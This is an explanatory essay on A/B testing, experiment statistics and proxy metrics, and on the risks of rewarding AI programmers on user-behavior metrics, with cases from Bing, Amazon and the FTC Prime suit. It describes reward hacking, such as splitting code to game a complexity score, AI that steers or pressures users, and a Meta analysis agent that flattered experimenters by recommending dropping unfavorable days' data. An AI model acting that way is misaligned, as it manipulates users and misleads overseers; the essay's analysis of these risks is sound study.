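# How metrics and A/B tests connect code to user behavior, and what happens when AI is rewarded on them

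## Code, metrics and what an AI programmer is rewarded for

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Companies that run websites and apps use these tests to decide which software changes to keep. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Netflix and others run thousands to tens of thousands of them every year, on everything from colors to ranking algorithms, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on A/B testing (2020).

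Companies decide A/B tests by measuring what people do, such as how many click, buy or come back. AI systems now write a growing share of the code being tested, and developers train those systems by rewarding some outputs over others. A company could therefore reward an AI programmer on the same measures it already uses to judge its products. That might produce a programmer that serves users better, or one that gets its reward by influencing them.

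### One change, from the edit to the logs

An online shop's checkout button might read "Continue". A programmer, human or AI, changes the text to "Complete my order" by editing the line of code that holds it. Small programs called automated tests then load the page, press the button and check that the payment form opens. A colleague reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and approves it or sends it back.

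Once the new code is approved, it goes onto the company's servers, but it usually runs for only some users at first. The programmer wraps it in a feature flag, a switch that turns a block of code on or off for particular users. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) describes an imaginary team that runs its automated tests with the flag on and off, then turns the feature on for its own staff, and then for a random 1% of users while watching revenue and engagement. If neither gets worse, the team turns the feature on for everyone.

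According to Spotify's *What is a Rollout?*, a team uses this gradual release, or rollout, to find out whether it can ship a change without breaking anything, not whether the change made the product better. To find that out, the shop runs an A/B test with the same flag. Half of its shoppers see one version, or variant, of the button, "Continue", and half see the other, "Complete my order". Software chooses the variant by putting each shopper's account number through a formula. The output looks random but is always the same for a given number, so a shopper who returns on Thursday sees the same button as on Tuesday.

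The shop's servers log which button each person saw and whether they then pressed it, paid, left or came back. The software that handles all this, from assigning buttons to comparing the results, is called an experimentation platform. It also uses statistics to work out whether a difference between variants is larger than chance would produce. Spotify's platform runs more than 10,000 experiments a year for over 300 teams, according to the company's *What is an Experimentation Platform?*

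The platform compares a metric, such as conversion, engagement or retention. Conversion is the share of people who take a desired step, out of those who could have. Spotify's *What is a Conversion Rate?* gives the example of a signup page with 1,000 visitors, 120 of whom create an account, which is a rate of 12%. Engagement is how much people use a product. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) reports that Gmail's team measured it as the percentage of active users who visited on five or more days of the past week. Retention is the share of users who come back, for instance the proportion of one week's active users who are still active three months later. Conversion is the obvious choice for a checkout button. If 60% of the shoppers who see "Continue" go on to pay, and 63% of those who see "Complete my order" do, the shop will probably keep the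 new wording.

Changes this small can have large effects. In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Kohavi and colleagues report that it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. Nobody at Bing had expected this. Companies measure mainly because of such surprises. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

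### Software that learns from people

Some software adjusts itself based on these logs, without a programmer changing it. A recommender system chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the products a shop suggests beside a cart. It learns from users' responses, but users can respond only to what it shows them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one result. A system that rarely shows someone a category collects little evidence about whether that person likes it. If a temporary campaign then shows more of the category, the person's reactions update the system, and the feed can stay different after the campaign ends.

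Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to repeat actions that earned a numerical reward. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss learns to favor the moves that led to wins. When no simple rule can determine the reward, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a human reaction, and use its prediction as the reward. A reward model trained on many pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, can score an answer that nobody has read.

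Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model might learn to split code into artificially small functions because this improves the code's score on a complexity metric. The example comes from *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool.

### Three rewards for the same button

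Now let an AI make the change to the checkout button. Its developer has to decide what earns the reward.

The simplest way to reward an AI programmer is to check whether its code passes tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-page version that saves the model's code beside a file of tests, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or time runs out. Real training works on the same principle. For example, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe from Amazon that rewards a coding agent on tests of this kind. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists alternatives, including similarity to a known good solution and rubrics based on the existing code. All of these rewards score the code, not its effect on users. Buttons labeled "Continue" and "Complete my order" both open the payment form, so both get a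 1, and training on that reward favors neither label.

Tests miss much of what programmers care about. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) cautions that the AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

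A developer can narrow this gap by rewarding code that people approve of. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes using reinforcement learning to make a coding model's output reflect human style and preferences in pull requests. A person reviewing the button may well consider the shoppers. They could reject "Last chance to buy!" as pushy, or like it because they expect it to sell. Either way, the reviewer's opinion determines the score before any shopper has seen the button. A model could also learn to please the reviewer. Chang and colleagues consider reward hacking a real risk when training on a preference reward, so they leave that step until last.

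The remaining choice is to wait for the A/B test and use its result as the reward. If *p* is the share of shoppers who pay, then

*R* = *p*(new wording) − *p*(old wording),

which in the example is 0.63 − 0.60, or 0.03. The code enters this formula only through what people do after seeing it. To see the difference, keep the code exactly as it is and replace the shop's customers with a crowd that finds the new wording presumptuous. The tests still pass and the reviewer's approval still stands, but *R* turns negative. Only the metric reward has the user's behavior inside it.

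Rewarding an AI programmer on metrics is attractive because many changes that improve a metric are good engineering. Kohavi and colleagues note that Amazon's sales fell by 1% when it slowed its pages by 100 milliseconds in an experiment, so training on sales would tend to favor faster pages. It would equally favor an "Only 2 left!" message that raised sales by the same amount, whether or not the message was true, because sales figures don't show whether a gain came from a clearer button or from pressure on buyers.

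### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Sales can rise after an AI's edit for several reasons, and the AI's role is different in each.

In the weakest case, the code affects users, but that effect plays no part in anyone's decision to write or keep the code. For example, a programmer fixes a fault that kept the button from loading on old phones, and more people buy. Practically all software has effects like this.

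A company may instead select changes by their measured effect. Microsoft kept the Bing headline change for this reason, and Amazon kept the shopping-cart recommendations that the engineer Greg Linden tested after his superiors had forbidden him to work on them. The recommendations won by such a wide margin that Amazon hurried to launch them. Revising a feature in response to users strengthens this selection. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021), drawing on seven months of experiments at LinkedIn, estimates that releasing features in phases and revising them along the way increased the improvement in the underlying metrics by a further 20%. This selection doesn't require foresight, so even if an AI wrote its variants at random, the company would still favor the persuasive ones.

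Training a model on the effect goes further, because it changes the model as well as the product. Cursor already does something close to this with its coding model, Composer. It gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, and can release an updated version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor's users are overseeing code, so their reactions resemble a reviewer's approval. If a shop did the same, it would reward the model based on shoppers' behavior, and the model would carry what it learned into its next job. It might use urgent wording everywhere because such wording had earned rewards, without predicting how any particular shopper would respond.

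A different kind of agent considers several wordings, predicts how shoppers will respond to each, and picks one because of that prediction. Only this is outcome-steering in the full sense, which means choosing actions because of their likely effects on the world, here on users. In principle, we can tell it apart from habit by changing the agent's information. Suppose the agent reads in its instructions that the shop's customers walk away from anything urgent. A model with a fixed habit still writes "Last chance!", while an agent that chooses by expected effects drops it. In practice the two are harder to distinguish, because a well-trained habit can also vary with the instructions.

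A company can also create such an agent without training on a metric, by giving a capable model the goal. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes its objectives from a request, looks up past experiments, proposes strategies for a recommender system, and refines or abandons them once live A/B test results arrive. Human experts can block a strategy that endangers the system, but they do not edit the strategies or intervene in judgments of their benefit. This design leaves plenty of room for an agent that predicts user behavior but does not require one, because an agent could do all this by copying what scored well before.

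Outcome-steering, or choosing something for its expected effect, is broader than manipulation. A designer does it when she enlarges the print because she expects customers to make fewer mistakes. The worry is that an AI doing this can find methods nobody has tried, including some its designers would have refused to use.

### A steerer or a better tool

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given the best-known argument that rewarding metrics produces systems that steer users. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, because it is easier to show predictable users things they will click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold, and asks for evidence. The argument, applied to an AI programmer,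 is that the reward counts purchases however they come about, and that some ways to increase purchases involve acting on shoppers' wants and fears. A more capable system would find more of those ways. Crude ones are already familiar. Spotify warns that a design that pressures people into converting will raise the conversion rate while making their experience worse.

The opposite expectation is that rewarding AI on metrics yields a better tool under human direction. People choose the metric, limit how far other measures may fall, and decide what to launch. Jackson and colleagues add that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark, and that "if our reward truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. Some current practice fits this expectation. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues,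 2026) describes an agent at Meta that retrieves and diagnoses experiment results while staff decide what to launch. Fetching and analyzing results makes up 45% of its use. At Spotify, where people use metrics to inform their decisions, *Beyond Winning* counts an experiment as successful if it yields enough valid information for a decision. About 64% do, far more than produce a winning variant.

Neither argument is complete. Russell's shows that changing users could increase reward, but not that training would find that strategy before it found better matching and faster pages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about a recommender system trained for watch time. The demonstrated gains came from which videos the system recommended, and the experiments did not isolate any effect from shaping users' later preferences. The case for a better tool depends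 heavily on its "if" condition, because conversion, engagement and retention are at best proxies for what users want. Human direction can also go wrong. Daley and colleagues found that in a number of sessions, Meta's agent went along with experimenters who hoped for a positive result, and recommended removing the readings from unfavorable days.

The two sides thus disagree on two factual questions: how closely the metrics track what people want, and how far into the future training counts the effects of a model's actions. If training rewards a model only for the current purchase, the model gets no reward for making the same shopper easier to sell to next month.

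## How experiments choose which code users receive

Companies have used A/B tests to choose code by its effect on users since long before AI systems wrote any of it. An AI rewarded on a test result gets no reward for an effect the test doesn't detect, so the test's ability to detect effects matters as much as the company's choice of metric.

### One test, from assignment to launch

In the checkout example, the shop's platform assigns each shopper at random to "Continue" or "Complete my order". The shop needs random assignment because people who come across a feature on their own usually differ from people who don't. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu) gives an example from Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software. Users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more of these problems and also cancel less.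 Randomization spreads heavy users about evenly over both groups, so only the wording consistently differs between them.

The button can influence only shoppers who reach the checkout page, so the shop starts counting shoppers in both groups when that page loads. Counting only those who press the button would be a mistake, because the wording affects who presses it.

The servers then log what each shopper does, and logging errors can look like changes in behavior. In one Microsoft experiment, adding code that slightly slowed the page seemed to make users click more. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in a paper also titled *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, traced the apparent gain to the way clicks were logged. Some browsers cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Automated visitors can also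 distort click counts. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), in *Online Experiments*, describe one that registered 600,000 clicks in a month.

Counting the people in each group is an easy way to check the random assignment. If the shop planned an even split and finds 44% of shoppers in one group and 56% in the other, something other than chance is causing the difference. The website Upworthy ran 32,487 A/B tests of its headlines between 2013 and 2015. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), a misconfigured cache served one version at a time for part of that period instead of randomizing by visitor, affecting roughly 22% of the tests.

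Now suppose that 5,000 shoppers see each wording, and that 3,000 of the first group and 3,150 of the second go on to pay. The difference in means is 0.63 − 0.60 = 0.03, or three percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the shop repeated the test with new shoppers, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 5,000 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0097,

or about one point. The measured difference is about 3.1 times its standard error. By convention, companies call a difference statistically significant when this ratio is above 1.96 in either direction, because a change with no effect would produce such a ratio only 5% of the time. The probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one, if the wording had no effect, is the p-value, here about 0.002. With 1,000 shoppers per wording, the same three points would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the shop could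 not rule out chance.

The chance that a statistically significant result is a fluke depends partly on how many of the tested ideas work, as Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer explain in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022). A p-value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance of a fluke, though people often read it that way. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 ideas truly improve the metric, and the tests are large enough to detect 80 of them. About 22 of the other 900 ideas (2.5%) will show a significant improvement by luck, so about 22 of the 102 apparent successes, or 22%, are false.

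Teams tend to follow a test from its first day and misread the early results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues show a graph in which one group starts behind the other and catches up steadily over four days, although both received the same page. They calculate that when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected after three weeks. A company that ended each test on its first good day would launch many useless changes. Some platforms use statistics that account for repeated looks at the data.

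Like a rollout, a test often reaches few people at first. In *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, Kohavi (2013) describes how many Bing features start in a small experiment and then widen to about 10% of users, while software shuts down tests that badly hurt key metrics. In *Empirical Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), Google staff mention tests on 1% or 5% of users, which is enough for a product with billions of users. Companies now choose between AI models in the same way. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares a new version of Microsoft's programming assistant with the old one on a small random share of users, usually for at least seven days to cover both weekdays and weekends.

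Finally, someone decides whether to launch the change. Before a test, companies usually choose an overall evaluation criterion, which defines success, and guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen beyond a set limit. When the results are mixed, the team often revises the change. Kohavi writes that when Bing added extra links to its ads, revenue rose but measures of user experience fell, probably because the ads took up more of the page. To compensate, the team lowered the average number of ads per search. The revised version still earned tens of millions of dollars a year more than the old one, without worsening the user measures overall.

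### How many users a test needs

The shop could detect the three-point increase with 5,000 shoppers per wording because it was a large effect, a relative improvement of 5%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) report that, in their experience with tens of thousands of tests, improvements are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. They add that the effect was rarely more than 0.3% in thousands of experiments at Bing.

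A standard rule gives the number of users each variant needs:

*n* = 16 × variance / difference²

The difference is the smallest true effect the company wants to be able to detect. The variance measures how much users differ on the metric. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user buys, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of users who do.

The 16 follows from two requirements. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and companies usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, which statisticians call 80% power. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured one below that threshold half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With *n* users per variant, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × variance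 / *n*). Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives 15.7 × variance / difference², and Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer round the 15.7 up to 16.

Take a shop where 5% of visitors buy, and which wants to detect a rise to 5.25%. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so each variant needs

16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600 users.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues would call that improvement a large win. Now take a service that 50% of users come back to, and which wants to detect a rise of 0.1 points. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each variant needs

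16 × 0.25 / 0.001² = 4,000,000 users.

Because the rule squares the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

If 50,000 new people arrive each day, the conversion test fills both of its groups in about five days, while the retention test takes 160 days. If retention means coming back after three months, the company then waits another three months to see whether the last arrivals come back. Meanwhile, other teams want the same users for their own tests. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) describes allocating this limited traffic as a central difficulty for companies that run many tests at once.

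Running a test longer doesn't always make it more precise. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues found that at Bing, visits per user varied so much more between people as the weeks passed that the percentage effect became no easier to measure. For such a metric, a company has to put more users into the test each day.

Even companies that care about slow outcomes therefore tend not to test them, for practical reasons. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on the experience of several large platforms, reports that a typical test lasts between three days and three months, with social media tests at the short end and travel booking tests much longer. A team with a week and a few hundred thousand users can get a usable answer about purchases but mostly noise about three-month retention, so it will usually test purchases and assume that retention follows.

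### Thousands of tests as a search

In 2013 Bing ran more than 250 tests on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them at once. Kohavi calculates that this made 30 billion possible versions of Bing. Testing has since grown. According to a 2019 report, the thirteen organizations at one industry meeting together tested more than 100,000 changes in a year. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that Microsoft alone now runs about 100,000 tests a year, and *Evaluating for the long term* cites "hundreds of thousands" for Meta.

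Few of these tests find large effects. One exception was Bing's longer ad headline, which within hours set off an alert for revenue that was too high. Such alerts usually mean a bug, such as billing advertisers twice, but the 12% gain was real and held up when the team repeated the test several times. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, Bing runs more than 10,000 tests a year, and a simple feature produces a gain that large only once every few years.

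Most ideas that teams test produce no improvement. Microsoft's success rate of about one in three is high for the industry, and rates are lower for products that teams have already spent years improving. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected published success rates and calculated, for each one, what share of statistically significant improvements would be false positives, assuming 80% statistical power.

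| Where | Ideas that succeeded | Significant improvements that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

Companies may count successes differently, so these rates are rough. They still mean that the better a product already is, the less a company can trust any single winning test.

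Together, the tests work as an optimizer. People propose variants, and the company scores them by how users behave and keeps the ones that score best. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list "fitness function", a term from software that imitates evolution, as another name for the overall evaluation criterion. A test often compares more than two variants. Microsoft once tested six designs of a home-search box on its real estate site, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues. Upworthy's tests compared an average of four or five combinations of headline and image.

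Choosing the best of many candidates produces real gains, but it also makes them look larger than they are. Suppose the shop writes 20 new wordings. Their true effects on sales vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and the shop measures each effect with a standard error of 0.1%. The measured effects are more spread out than the true ones, because luck adds to the variation:

√(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224%

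The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning wording will look about 1.87 × 0.224 ≈ 0.42% better than the old one. True differences account for 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²), or 80%, of the variance in the measured results, so on average only 80% of the winner's lead is real, a true effect of about 0.33%. The rest of the lead comes from luck that helped the wording win and won't repeat after launch.

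Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Noisier measurements make it larger. If the standard error were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the winner would appear to be 0.53% better but would actually be only 0.26% better.

In 2023 a marketing journal published an A/B test of 919 visits in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three sites belonging to SeaWorld and the Norwegian retailer Coop, with around two million users or more on each. They measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. A test as small as the original could reach significance only if it measured a very large effect, so any significant result from it was bound to be an exaggeration.

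Companies can correct for the curse by shrinking their estimates, as in the 80% calculation above, or by repeating the winning test. This is worth doing because small gains add up. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb search raised conversion by 6% over a year and a half, with the average successful experiment contributing 0.3%. At Airbnb search's 8% success rate, about 20 of the 250 would have succeeded, and 20 gains of 0.3% compound to about 6%.

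The errors also accumulate from test to test. If the shop ran its 20-wording contest every week for a year, launched each winner, and kept finding ideas of the same quality, sales would rise by about 19%, but a manager adding up the test results would expect 24%.

### Shifting traffic during the test

When a test splits shoppers evenly among 20 wordings, 19 out of every 20 see a wording that ends up losing. Bandit algorithms reduce that share by moving traffic toward the better variants while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has a similar choice, and must divide coins between trying each one and playing the one that has paid best so far.

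Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, settles this trade-off with random draws. For the checkout button it works as follows:

1. For each wording, the software keeps a probability distribution over the share of shoppers who would pay. At first the distribution is wide, because almost any share is plausible.
2. When a shopper arrives, the software draws one share at random from each wording's distribution.
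3. It shows the shopper the wording with the higher draw.
4. It records whether the shopper paid and updates that wording's distribution, which becomes narrower as results accumulate.

Suppose 100 shoppers have seen each wording, and 60 of them paid with "Continue" and 63 with "Complete my order". The distributions still overlap heavily, so the new wording wins the draw only about two times in three. If the shares are the same after 1,000 shoppers each, it wins about 92% of the time, and after 5,000 each, about 99.9%. The software shows the weaker wording less and less often but never drops it entirely, in case its early results were bad luck.

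A contextual bandit does the same separately for different kinds of user. Suppose half of the shop's customers are new and half are returning. Among new customers, 52% pay with "Continue" and 60% with "Complete my order". Among returning customers, 68% pay with "Continue" and 66% with "Complete my order". The overall averages are still 60% and 63%, so an ordinary A/B test would give everyone "Complete my order". A contextual bandit would learn to show it only to new customers, and 64% of all shoppers would pay. In practice the software usually has many details about each shopper, such as device, time of day and past purchases, and trains a model to predict the response from all of them.

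Bandits have drawbacks that keep ordinary A/B tests in use. If the software moves traffic toward the new wording just before a weekend when everyone buys more, a simple comparison of averages will make the wording look more effective than it is. Bandits also need quick outcomes to choose what to show the next shopper. A purchase within minutes can inform that choice, but a return visit three months later comes after the traffic has already moved. A bandit therefore usually optimizes an even more immediate measure than the A/B test it replaces.

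### What selection can do without foresight

People who run tests are poor at predicting the results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues quote Regis Hadiaris of the lender Quicken Loans, who after five years of testing could guess a result correctly only about a third of the time. The products improved anyway because the companies kept the changes that worked, and they didn't need to predict which ones would.

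Selecting for small effects can also produce a page that pressures people, even if nobody intended it. If urgent phrases sell slightly better, keeping each week's winner for a year will fill the checkout page with them, and the page will look as if someone designed it around a theory of what makes people buy. A contextual bandit would also show the urgent phrases mostly to the customers who respond to them. A product that steers its users is therefore weak evidence that the AI that wrote it was trying to steer them.

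The first limit of selection is that it can find only what someone has proposed. Bing's ad headline had no effect during its six months in the backlog. In the earlier example, going from 20 wordings to 200, each measured just as precisely, would raise the winner's true effect only from about 0.33% to 0.49%, and it would take ten times as many users. Writing bolder variants would help more. If the true effects of the 20 wordings varied by 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the winner's true effect would be about 0.72%. An AI that can predict users' reactions could do better still, and speed up the search, by leaving out weak candidates before any user saw them, although the search already works without such predictions.

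Testing one change at a time also makes it hard to find improvements that depend on several changes together. Suppose a clearer checkout needs a new button, a new form and a new order of pages, but each of these confuses people on its own. The shop would reject all three in separate tests and never discover that they work well together. To find this out, someone has to think of the whole design first and test it as a single change.

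The choice of code also depends only on effects that appear before the test ends, which matters more if effects often change later. Users may click on a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, or dislike a new layout until they get used to it. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues looked for such reversals at Microsoft and found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. This is reassuring about the first weeks, but it doesn't cover outcomes that take longer than the tests to appear.

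Their paper also gives evidence that an experiment can affect people's behavior after it ends. Bing reused the same groups of users in successive tests, which let the team follow them over time. After one 47-day experiment, the two groups kept visiting at different rates for about three weeks, even though both were getting the same version again. In another experiment, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and three months later those users still had not fully returned to their earlier behavior. Microsoft treated these lasting effects as contamination because they could bias the next test, and recommended reshuffling users for each experiment. Reshuffling protects the next test, but it also spreads the affected users across both new groups, so comparing those groups no longer reveals the changed behavior.

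## What engagement, conversion and retention miss

Engagement, conversion and retention are proxy metrics, quick measures that a company uses in place of something slow or hard to measure. For example, a company can count clicks the same day and use them in place of how much the product helped people, which it can't count. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with what it replaces. For all three metrics, there are documented cases in which the number rose, or allegedly rose, while users were worse off.

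### Engagement: more searches from worse results

Engagement metrics, such as searches, clicks or minutes spent, are proxies for usefulness because people tend to use a helpful product more. The link is weak for a search engine, since someone who finds a good answer right away has no reason to search again.

A bug in a Bing experiment showed Microsoft that queries and revenue can rise when search results get worse. The bug gave one group of users very poor results, and Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now compared well with the results. Bing's executives were trying to raise both revenue and Bing's share of all searches, so the bug counted as a success by their measures. The revenue gain was more than twice the 12%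 from Bing's longer ad headline, so an AI rewarded on revenue would have received more reward for making the search results worse than for lengthening the headline.

To find a better measure, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose an average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22 without anyone visiting more often. If users then get fed up and come back only 8 times a month, the total drops to 17.6, 12% below where it started. A short test would record the initial increase but could easily end before users start leaving.

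The number of users can't help judge a test, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it can fall when people find answers sooner or when they give up. Bing therefore preferred sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues assume this without testing it. Sessions per user is noisy even in long tests, but bad search results are less likely to inflate it than queries per session.

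Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion. The blogger acolyer, in *A dirty dozen*, summarizes Microsoft's advice on choosing one. It should respond within a short test and also indicate long-term business value and user satisfaction. Since few metrics do both, companies often combine several with weights, for example:

score = 0.8 × change in sessions per user + 0.2 × change in revenue per user

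To set the weights, a company has to decide in advance how much of one metric it would give up for another, but the weighted score then lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. With this score, the bug's 30% revenue gain adds 6 points. Sessions per user would have to fall by 7.5% to cancel that, and a two-week test might not record any fall.

Guardrail metrics rule out such an exchange. Page load time is a guardrail on Bing, so a feature that earns more money but slows the pages too much should not launch. But a guardrail works only if the test can detect the harm. Suppose a change reduces visits by 0.5%, and the test measures visits with a standard error of 0.5%. The fall will be statistically significant only about 17% of the time, so a company that treats "no significant harm" as "no harm" will usually launch the change. Twenty such changes would reduce its visits by almost 10%.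 The company could instead require the test to show that any harm is below a set limit, but that takes many more users.

Guardrails cover only the harms a team has thought to measure, and guardrails on averages can also miss harm to a minority. As acolyer notes, a feature can improve the experience overall and still make it much worse in one country or browser, and Microsoft's platform automatically searches every experiment for such differences.

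Click rates can also mislead in the opposite direction, so a team that watches only the rate could undo a good change. When Microsoft moved a module higher up the MSN homepage, the module's click rate fell by 40% because many more people saw it. But more people clicked on it than before, and revenue rose.

### Conversion: pop-ups and accidental members

Conversion is a proxy for people getting something they want. A purchase is better evidence of this than a click, because it costs money. But a sale may reduce later visits to the shop, which the sales figure doesn't measure.

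Greg Linden, the engineer behind Amazon's shopping-cart recommendations, recalls in *Puzzling outcomes in A/B testing* (2012) that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they brought in more revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it. His account is brief and gives no figures, and the tests measured revenue rather than conversion. Stronger evidence comes from *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads*, which draws on three natural experiments with 10 million people in all and finds that people avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads on its front page.

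A confusing page can raise conversion by signing up people who don't realize they have joined anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of doing this with Prime, its $14.99-a-month membership for fast delivery and streaming. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), shoppers who were checking out saw a page with a large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial of Prime, which became a paid membership unless the shopper canceled. To decline, the shopper had to find a small link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

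The FTC alleges that Amazon repeatedly tested clearer versions and gave them up because they reduced sign-ups:

- In 2018 a team showed a small share of US shoppers a button reading "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks", and the price and automatic renewal outside the small print. Subscription numbers suffered, and the Prime organization ended the project.
- In June 2019 a senior executive told the Prime organization to improve the page as far as it could "while not hurting signups".
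- In September 2020 Amazon launched similar changes for US shoppers, including a real button for declining. Subscriptions fell, Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and executives reversed the changes by the end of the year.
- In 2021 staff advised against clearer sign-up pages in a memo, citing the "shock to business performance".

These are one side's allegations, based on Amazon's internal documents, and the public version of the complaint blacks out the size of each fall. Even with the full figures, we couldn't tell whether clearer wording had prevented mistaken sign-ups or put off people who would have enjoyed Prime. Suppose 10,000 shoppers see each page. On the unclear page, 800 join, 200 of them by mistake. On the clear page, 620 join, 20 of them by mistake. Conversion drops from 8% to 6.2%, but the number of people who join intentionally stays at 600. Conversion would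 drop by the same amount if nobody joined by mistake on either page and the clearer wording put off 180 people who would have enjoyed Prime.

To tell these cases apart, a company has to find out what people intended, for instance by surveying them. The FTC alleges that Amazon asked people why they canceled Prime, and that between November 2018 and February 2019 some answered that they had not meant to sign up. Surveying people who cancel leaves out everyone who never notices the charge, so it tends to understate the problem. Surveys also can't reveal an influence that people are unaware of, and neither can the rating buttons under a chatbot's answers.

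The survey results also counted for little in the decision. According to the FTC, Amazon judged the Prime organization largely by subscriber numbers and a separate design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. Each group argued for what would improve its own score. The design group wanted the clearer page, but the Prime organization opposed it and controlled the checkout page. An AI programmer rewarded on sign-ups would have the same incentive as the Prime organization, and nobody judged on a different score would argue against it unless the company assigned someone to do so.

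Some Amazon staff also criticized the tests themselves, writing in 2020 that they used the existing page as the baseline. If people sign up by mistake on that page, those sign-ups count toward the number any new page has to match, which puts a clear page at a disadvantage.

No court has decided whether the FTC's account of the tests is right. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington did find that Amazon violated the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing information before disclosing all the important terms of Prime, as recorded in its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). According to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*, the judge left the other allegations under that law for trial because the facts were in genuine dispute. The trial began on September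 22, 2025, and the two sides settled three days later. Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations. In its motion to dismiss, Amazon had argued that it disclosed the terms clearly and obtained consent. Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quotes Amazon's statement that the company and its executives "have always followed the law".

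The settlement requires a clear way to decline, a sign-up button that mentions Prime, and the price and renewal terms on the sign-up page. These requirements closely resemble the changes that the FTC says Amazon had tested and dropped.

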